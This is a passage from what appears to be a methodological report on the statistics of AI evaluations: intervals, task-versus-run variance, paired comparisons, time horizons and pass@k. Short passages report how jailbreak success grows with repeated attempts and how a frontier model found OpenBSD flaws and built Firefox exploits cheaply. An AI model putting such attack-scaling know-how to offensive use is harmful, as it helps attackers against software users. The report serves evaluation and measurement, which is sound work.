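D'Oro and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval for repeated runs of a single task. As they report, its coverage is close to the stated level even with three runs, but this is true on average and not for every success rate. If a model succeeds 1.7% of the time, ten runs will usually produce no successes, and the interval will contain the true rate. But a single success raises the lower end of the interval to 1.8%, just above the true rate, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, guarantees at least 95% coverage for every rate but is wider. For three successes in ten runs, it extends from 7% to 65%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious for general use, but the guarantee seems worth the extra width when the claim is that a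 dangerous behavior is rare.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran newer simulations for samples of 15 to 100 and also recommends Wilson's interval for a single pass-or-fail score. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If all ten runs fail, every new sample contains only failures, so the bootstrap, like the usual interval, shows no uncertainty. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15, which would exclude AISI's ten runs. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, and it seems too strict for a single success rate. The interval for three successes in ten runs, 11% to 60%, is very wide, but readers who see only "three out of ten" may well imagine a narrower one.

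### Error bars that show one standard error

Even a correctly calculated standard error can mislead readers on a chart. Many charts of AI results have bars that extend one standard error above and below the score. Arawjo's essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* explains that with a large sample, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as long.

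For the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, the standard errors are 14.5 and 15.5 points. Error bars of one standard error would run from 15.5% to 44.5% for three completions and from 44.5% to 75.5% for six. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 37% for the difference, but many readers of a chart would conclude that the newer checkpoint was clearly better, because the bars would just barely not overlap. Even with large samples, two bars of equal length that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 16%.

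Using 95% intervals removes most of the false alarms but can hide real differences. According to Arawjo, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.6%, well below the usual 5% threshold. Two intervals can therefore overlap a little even when the difference is significant.

Readers often can't tell what kind of error bar they are looking at. Arawjo found that Scale AI published scores with an unexplained "±", and that Anthropic described the sampling method behind its bars without saying whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, did label its bars as 95% intervals. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, which avoids the problem if the table labels the number as a standard error.

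A claim that one model beats another is clearest when published with an interval for the difference between them. Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe that builds this interval from the two models' Wilson intervals. For the Mythos Preview checkpoints, it gives a range from 12 points worse to 60 points better.

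## Is it better to add tasks or to repeat the same ones?

If a claim is about tasks in general, an evaluator learns more from a run on a new task than from another run on an old one. Repeating tasks is still worthwhile when new ones are expensive to make, when the claim is about one fixed test, or when the evaluator wants to compare two models on the same tasks.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose an evaluator picks n tasks at random from a large pool, runs a model K times on each and averages the results. The score can differ from the model's true average over the pool for two reasons. The tasks picked may be unusually easy or hard, and the model's runs on them may go unusually well or badly by chance.

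Miller separates the two. Let x be the model's success probability on a randomly chosen task. Its variance across the pool is the between-task variance, V_task. One run on a task has variance x(1 − x), and the average of this over the pool is the run-to-run variance, V_run. Averaging K runs of each task divides V_run by K, and averaging over n tasks divides everything by n:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}/K}{n}$$

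More tasks shrink both terms, while more runs per task shrink only the second.

In Miller's example, the tasks' success probabilities, x, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_task is 1/12. V_run is the average of x minus the average of x², or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run per task, the two add up to a variance of 1/4. Two runs per task cut that by a third, and four cut it by half. More runs can't remove more than two thirds of it, because the 1/12 from the choice of tasks remains.

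The table gives standard errors for 100 tasks of this kind, first for generalized accuracy (the whole pool) and then for benchmark accuracy (these 100 tasks).

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 200 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 400 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
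| 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |

For pass-or-fail tasks, V_task and V_run add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. The split depends on the model and the tasks. If a model had a 50% chance on every task, repeating an old task would be as good as adding a new one, whereas if it always passed half the tasks and always failed the other half, repeating a task would give no new information.

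Real evaluations fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take human experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of passing each mixed task was 50%, V_run was half of V_task, and repetition could remove at most a third of the variance. In *AgentLens*, a mid-range model had mixed results on 16 of 32 test points over five runs. V_run there works out at about 1.8 times V_task, close to Miller's example.

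An evaluator needs at least two runs per task to separate the variance between runs (V_run) from the variance between tasks. With one run each, 50 passes in 100 tasks could come from 100 tasks that the model passes half the time, or from 50 it always passes and 50 it always fails. It also helps to keep each task's result from every run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways of estimating V_run from five runs of 100 tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of passing. One uses only the five total scores, and the other averages the variance within each task. The variance of the first estimate is about 500 times that of the second.

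Lowering the temperature can turn run-to-run variance into between-task variance, which repetition can't reduce. If the questions in Miller's example are true-or-false, every success probability becomes 0 or 1 at temperature 0, so V_run falls to zero but V_task triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and between-task variance was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

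If a model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, an evaluator can eliminate run-to-run variance without changing the model's behavior. The evaluator reads the probability the model assigns to the correct token, which equals the average score over unlimited runs. This doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before they answer.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

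If an evaluator can make N runs in total and new tasks are free, running each task K times allows N/K tasks, and the variance is (K·V_task + V_run)/N. This is smallest when K is 1. In Miller's example, running 400 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for 100 tasks run four times each and 5.0 for 40 tasks run ten times each.

New tasks are rarely free. Someone has to write them, build the environment and check the scoring. For most of its tasks, METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt them, so that it knows how long they take. Suppose each new task costs c_t and each run c_r. A task with K runs then costs c_t + K·c_r, and a budget B pays for B/(c_t + K·c_r) such tasks, so the variance is

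$$\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}\right)\frac{c_t + K c_r}{B}$$

When multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on K. One, K·V_task·c_r, grows with the number of runs, and the other, V_run·c_t/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{run}}\, c_t}{V_{\text{task}}\, c_r}}$$

If V_run is twice V_task and a task costs 50 times as much as a run, the best K is the square root of 2 × 50, or 10 runs per task. At $500 per task and $10 per run, a $60,000 budget would cover 100 tasks with 10 runs each, for a standard error of 3.2 points. The same budget would cover 117 tasks with one run each or 40 tasks with 100 runs each, but either design would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

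The evaluator doesn't need to know the costs and variances precisely, because the standard error changes little when the number of runs per task is near the best value. In this example, five or twenty runs per task would give a standard error of 3.3 points, about 3% higher than with ten.

The cost of a task also depends on how often evaluators reuse it. If they use the same 500-dollar task to test 25 models, it costs 20 dollars per model, and the best number of runs per task falls from ten to two. With a large public benchmark, new tasks cost almost nothing until the evaluator has used them all, so it makes sense to run every task once before repeating any, except for a small sample repeated to measure run-to-run variance.

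### When the claim is about one fixed test

If an evaluator wants to know only how well a model does on the tasks in a particular test, the tasks are fixed, so V_task drops out and the variance is V_run/(nK). Adding tasks would change the test, so repetition is the only way to measure the score more precisely.

Wang mentions two cases where the specific questions are what matters: driving-theory tests with published questions, and sets of important unsolved problems. Developers also make a claim about a fixed set of tests when they run it every night to check that a new version of an agent hasn't become worse.

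NIST points out that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for this purpose. With ten runs on each of the 100 tasks in the table, it would give a standard error of 3.2 points instead of the correct 1.3.

The opposite mistake is to use the variation in total score between runs as the error bar for a claim about tasks in general. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, for doing this. In the 60,000-run study of coding agents, Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold averaged 63.5% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes. But as an estimate for similar tasks in general, the score of a single pass has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging ten passes reduces this only to about 1.9, because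 most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

*AgentLens* reports that its quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale over five runs, and treats this as evidence that its small set of tasks is stable. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect changes on those tasks, but it doesn't show that another set of the same size would give a similar score. The model passed 72.5% of the automated checks, and the standard error of that pass rate is about 2.8 points for repeated runs on the same 32 test points but at least 5.6 points as an estimate for the wider population of coding work they represent.

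### Tasks and runs that come in groups

The 5.6-point figure is a minimum because the 32 test points aren't independent. They consist of 16 scenarios, each with one neutral and one rude simulated user. If a scenario includes unusually difficult code, the agent will probably do poorly with both users.

Many tests have such groups, or clusters. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. MGSM contains 250 grade-school math problems in ten languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the groups as independent rather than the individual questions:

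$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of questions in the same cluster. A pair adds to the variance if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, these additions and subtractions roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the scores in a cluster are always identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

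Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. The standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, it rose by only 10%, so an evaluator can't guess the size of the correction from the layout of the test.

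Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster. Running 100 tasks ten times each gives 1,000 results, but treating them as independent observations would give a standard error of 1.6 points in Miller's example, half the correct figure for the whole pool. The solution is to average each task's runs first and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

The hierarchical bootstrap handles groups when the result is more complicated than an average. AISI uses it for time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete. The program draws a new set of tasks at random, allowing repeats, and then draws from each task's runs in the same way. It calculates the time horizon from this new data set and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

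These bootstrap intervals tend to be a little too wide because the original task averages already include random variation from the original runs, and resampling the runs adds more. In Miller's example with six runs per task, the standard error of the average is about 10% too large. The bootstrap also can't produce kinds of tasks that are missing from the original set, which matters more for the most capable models.

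### A time horizon that more runs can hardly narrow

METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 95% interval for this horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

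More runs per task would narrow that interval only slightly. Suppose the model's success probabilities on tasks of 16 hours or more were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With six runs on each of five tasks, its average success rate on such tasks would have a standard error of 14.9 percentage points. Unlimited runs on the same five tasks would reduce this to 12.9, while adding 15 tasks, with six runs each, would reduce it to 7.5. The time horizon also depends on shorter tasks, so its interval wouldn't shrink in exactly these proportions. But the upper end depends mainly on the longest tasks, because the shorter ones can't show where the model starts to fail.

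*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks a model can solve and others it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

AISI's suite for measuring time horizons in hacking has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A thousand more runs of those six would probably almost all succeed, and AISI still wouldn't know how long a task has to be before the model becomes unreliable. AISI also timed only a few people on those six tasks, so the human times are uncertain, and more runs of the model can't reduce that uncertainty.

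Horizon estimates also depend on the assumed curve relating task difficulty to human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside this range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When there are few tasks, the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve, and repeating those tasks does little to test that assumption.

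METR has since added tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

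When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. With K runs per task for each model, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\omega^2 + V_{\text{run},A}/K + V_{\text{run},B}/K}{n}$$

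where ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the gap between the models' success probabilities. If both models find the same tasks hard, ω² is small.

Pairing and repetition work best together. Take two models like the one in Miller's example, whose success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. With one run per task, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by only 17%, because the luck of individual runs makes up most of it and the models don't share that luck. With unlimited runs, pairing cuts the variance in half, from 1/6 to 1/12 before dividing by the number of tasks. (Miller gives 1/9 instead of 1/12, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12, and the figures below use that.)

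With 198 questions and one run per question, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.9 points. With ten runs per question, the difference detectable at the same 80% chance falls to 6.8 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would require about 3,600 questions with one run each, or about 1,000 with ten runs each.

Wang measured run-to-run and between-task variance using more than 100,000 pairs of models on a range of tests. In paired comparisons, run-to-run variance was usually larger. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for models with similar overall scores. Pairing removes much of the variance from this shared difficulty but none of the run-to-run variance.

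Wang illustrates the gain with a model that solves half of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" means running each problem enough times to remove most of the run-to-run variance.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
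| Paired, averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would produce a p-value below 5%. If the true difference were exactly that size, an evaluator would observe a difference that large only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of observing one, the true difference would have to be about 40% larger.

The gain can be greater when the models are closely related. Wang compared two versions of a model, trained in different ways from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. The between-task part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run-to-run part. In a paired comparison with one run per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints from each training run raised it to 3.5.

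Wang also found that in most tests, the paired standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Readers can use this approximation for published results based on one run per task. For a model that scores 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points over a similar model isn't significant evidence that it is better on tasks in general.

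These findings come only from tests that score answers for correctness, and Wang didn't correct for clusters. The pattern can also reverse at low temperatures, as it did on CRUXEval. With enough runs, any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, however small. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has 61%, an evaluator can eventually show that the second is better, but must still decide whether one percentage point matters.

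### How many passes to run

For a fixed test, an evaluator can calculate the number of passes from the standard deviation of the total score between passes, σ. The average of n passes has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) for n gives the number of passes per model:

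$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ = 1.5 points, the median in the 60,000-run study, the formula gives 9 passes per model for a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement, as Bjarnason and colleagues calculated. On a 500-task benchmark, that is 4,500 and 18,000 runs per model. Pairing doesn't reduce these numbers because, on a fixed test, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and the random variation between runs is independent across models.

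The formula covers only run-to-run variance, so the 36 passes might show a one-point improvement on those 500 tasks without showing that it extends to similar tasks. If the models' success probabilities were spread evenly and had a correlation of 0.5, as in the example above, an evaluator with 500 tasks could not reliably detect a general difference smaller than about 3.6 points, even with unlimited passes.

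For closely related models, the limit is much lower. In Wang's comparison of two training methods, the between-task part of the standard error was a sixth of the run-to-run part. At that ratio, 36 passes per model would be enough to detect a general difference of about 1.4 points. Repetition is therefore most useful to developers who want to know whether a small change improved their own agent.

### Estimating the difficulty of each question

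The calculations so far treat each question's average as a separate number. An evaluator can sometimes get more precise results from the same runs by modeling how hard each question is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which is the full text of NIST AI 800-3, do this with generalized linear mixed models, a method long established in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

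$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

The method usually assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's width along with the abilities. It uses all the results together, so it doesn't have to estimate each question's difficulty from a handful of runs alone.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging over repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates themselves were similar.

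The method also shows where repetition would help, which average scores alone do not. The models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models were more consistent on each individual table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. For a claim about general ability, extra runs should therefore reduce the uncertainty more on "Formal Fallacies", while extra questions are relatively more valuable for "Penguins in a Table".

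The narrower intervals depend on the mixed model's assumptions. For example, if some questions have wrong answer keys and every AI model fails them, a bell curve may describe the question difficulties badly. NIST notes that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages but also provide ways to check some of them. The estimated difficulties can help an evaluator find suspicious questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

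The variance formulas assume that the questions are a random sample from the wider population, but benchmark builders usually choose tasks that are easy to score or hard for the models of the time. Neither more runs nor a better statistical model corrects for that choice.

### Repeating only the unstable tasks

In *AgentLens*, half of the 32 test points gave the same result in all five runs, so repeating them further seems wasteful. If their results really never changed, spending every run on the other 16 would halve the variance of the score on this fixed test without adding runs.

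But five identical results don't prove that a task is stable. If the evaluator records a task as 100% after five passes and stops repeating it, any overestimate is never corrected, while further runs do correct the underestimates on tasks where the model happened to fail. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% on every task. After five runs, about 59% of the tasks would have perfect records and stay at 100%. Even if further runs measured all the others perfectly, the final score would be about 96%. The same procedure makes a weak model look weaker, because many tasks that the model rarely passes are recorded as 0% after five failures. The procedure therefore exaggerates differences between strong and weak models.

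Pooling all the runs causes a different bias. The model in *AgentLens* passed 72.5% of its 160 runs overall, but only 51% of those on the unstable points. If it had five more runs on each unstable point and still passed 51% of them, the pooled success rate would fall to about 65% because those harder points would count twice as much. Averaging the runs within each point first, and then averaging across points, avoids this.

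Rerunning only the failures is worse. If an evaluator ran the model once at each point, reran the failures and counted a pass on either attempt as a success, the expected score would rise from 72.5% to about 85% with no change in the model.

An evaluator can still give unstable tasks more runs without these biases by using the first round only to decide how many new runs each task gets. Every task needs at least one new run, even if it looked stable, and the final score should use only the new runs, with each task counting equally. Because this method discards the first round's data, it is worthwhile only when the second round is much larger. To compare two models, the evaluator should run the first round on both, because tasks that are unstable for one may be easy or impossible for the other.

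## Can the model do it once, or does it do it every time?

A model that succeeds in 70% of its runs at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only about 17% of the time. Someone who can check each result and keep a good one needs only one success, while someone who has to act on every result needs all five.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

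For independent runs of a task with success probability p, the chances of at least one success in k runs (pass@k) and of k successes in k runs (pass^k) are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With k = 1, both equal p.

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of m recorded runs succeeded. Putting c/m in place of p gives a biased estimate of pass@k. With three successes in ten runs, this method gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, shows the bias and uses a different estimate.

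Suppose the evaluator writes the ten results on cards and draws five without putting any back. There are 252 possible hands, and 21 of them contain only failures. The other 231 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 231/252, or 0.917. For pass@2 and pass^2, there are 45 possible pairs. Twenty-one are two failures, three are two successes and the remaining 21 are mixed, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.533, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067. In general,

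$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where the expression with m above k is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over many repetitions of the study. Any five of the ten runs are a fair trial of five attempts, so the probability that they include a success is exactly pass@5. Averaging over all 252 hands doesn't change that expected value.

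The simpler estimate is biased because the random errors in c/m no longer cancel once it is raised to a power. If p is 30%, the true pass@5 is 0.832. Over many ten-run studies, the card-drawing estimate averages 0.832, while the simpler one averages 0.760. For pass^k, the simpler estimate is too high on average. The true pass^2 is 0.09, but the simpler estimate averages 0.111.

In a single study, the unbiased estimate can still be less accurate than the simpler one. If p is 30% and exactly three of ten runs succeed, the simpler estimate is exactly right and the unbiased one is too high. The unbiased estimate has the advantage when an evaluator averages over many tasks, because its errors tend to cancel and the simpler estimate's bias does not.

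The number of recorded runs, m, has to be at least k, and preferably much larger. When m and k are both 10, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues ran each problem 200 times to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases in place of the number of runs in the formula. Ten tests of one program evaluate only one attempt to write it.

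### The same average with different tasks

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator estimates pass@k and pass^k on each task and averages over the tasks. The average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate either metric. The table shows three hypothetical benchmarks on which a model averages 50%.

| Success probabilities on the tasks | pass@5 | pass@100 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 97% | nearly 100% | 3% |
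| Spread evenly between 0 and 100% | 83% | 99% | 17% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last case, users can learn which tasks to give the model, but in the first they can't predict any result. Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

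Pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, but most users bring a different task each time. On the second benchmark in the table, a model has a 0.5⁵, or 3%, chance of succeeding at five different tasks chosen at random, far below its pass^5 of 17%. Pass^5 is higher because a model that has succeeded four times at one task is probably good at that task, whereas four successes on unrelated tasks do little to predict the fifth result. Pass^k therefore measures consistency, and it can greatly overstate how long a user will go without a failure.

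### Retries need a reliable check

An attacker can retry after each failure and stop at the first success. A mathematician whose software checks proofs automatically can do the same. The relevant measure for both is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts they can make.

An airline that uses an agent to answer refund requests, however, needs consistent answers. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves the same request in three of five runs and denies it in the other two. Each customer receives the answer from only one run, so the airline can't choose the best of five.

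Retries also don't help users who can't tell which run succeeded. If they pick one of k results at random, their chance of a correct one is still pass@1. To measure how much a check adds, Chen and colleagues gave the 164 problems in HumanEval to a version of Codex with extra training on a separate set of correct programs. It solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems, but finding that program required the same tests that determined the score. When the researchers instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, roughly the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, they solved 44.5%, which kept only about a sixth of the gain from 100 attempts.

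Guessing can inflate pass@k until it has little to do with ability. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the other questions has a pass@10 of only 60%, so it would rank below the guesser. Pass@k is more meaningful for tasks such as writing a program, where a random attempt almost never succeeds.

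The best sampling temperature can also depend on the measure. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. Published values of pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different temperatures, and a user may not be able to match both with a single setting.

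### How success grows with more attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the probability that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

Averages over a benchmark rise more slowly. In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* that the average success rate on mathematical problems follows a power law in the number of attempts:

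$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When the average is close to 1, the left side is approximately the share of tasks still unsolved. With b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern that year for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

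Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential curves for single tasks can average to a power law. They reanalyzed the earlier data, which covered 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful requests, and confirmed that the curve for each task was exponential. The power law comes from tasks with very small success probabilities. After 100 attempts, a model has almost certainly solved a task with a 10% success rate, but there is still about a 90% chance that it hasn't solved one with a 0.1% success rate. The average depends more on these tasks as the number of attempts grows.

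If the success probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1). That is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If p were 50% for every task, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general result. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share for large k is proportional to

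$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp = \Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. A value of b below 1 means that tasks become denser toward zero, so extra attempts bring slower progress. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law on average implies this pattern of very hard tasks.

The theory also explains an exception. When Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the average success rate rose faster than any power law. The attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise.

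An evaluator can use the same idea to forecast success at larger numbers of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of success probabilities across tasks, including tasks with probabilities too small to measure, and then calculate pass@k from the curve. In simulated data, this method's relative error in estimating b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to observed pass@k values. But the simulated data followed a power law by design. On a real benchmark, a task that a model has failed 1,000 times might have a success probability of one in 5,000, or it might be impossible for that model. If many tasks are impossible, average pass@k will level off below 100%, and a forecast based on a power law will be too optimistic.

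### The cost of a finding includes the failures

The data behind these power laws come from models from 2024 and earlier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later used a much more capable model to search for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. About a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total, turned up a serious flaw that had been there for 27 years and several dozen other findings.

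The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, that number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. If a run costs r dollars and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average and costs r/p. At $20 per run and one success per thousand runs, the expected cost is $20,000. The actual cost could be much higher, since the first thousand runs have a 37% chance of producing no success, and the first three thousand, which cost $60,000, have a 5% chance.

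The price of a success also depends on what counts as one. If the OpenBSD search produced about 40 findings and all of them were worth having, each cost at most about $500. For someone who wanted only a flaw as serious as the worst one found, the price is the full cost of the search.

Each run in the search examined a different file, so the results don't give a pass@1000. The model first ranked OpenBSD's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and Anthropic assigned them to runs in that order, starting with the most promising. A thousand runs with identical instructions might have found the same few flaws again and again. The result shows what a well-organized search can achieve for the money, but not how often Mythos Preview would find that flaw if it examined the same file repeatedly.

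Anthropic could keep the successes because most of the flaws involved misuse of a computer's memory, which a standard tool detects automatically. Another instance of Mythos Preview then filtered out reports of minor problems. Anthropic also hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to the software's developers. The professionals reviewed 198 reports across many projects and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Where no automatic check exists, reviewing a thousand outputs by hand could easily cost more than producing them.

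A model's success rate matters even after it has succeeded once. Anthropic had models try to turn already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic reran the experiment. If the number of attempts was similar, Mythos Preview was about 90 times as likely to succeed on each attempt, and an attacker paying the same price per run would spend about a ninetieth as much per success.

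### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents have become more reliable as their average scores have improved. The university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an early edition of the study, with 14 models, twelve metrics and over 500 benchmark runs. A "run" here apparently means a full pass over a benchmark, not a run of a single task. The current edition covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

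The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. The other 24 airline tasks in the original τ-bench set contained errors. The twelve metrics fall into four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | How much results, types of action, order of actions and use of resources vary between runs |
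| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy falls with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | How well an agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety (2) | How often an agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are |

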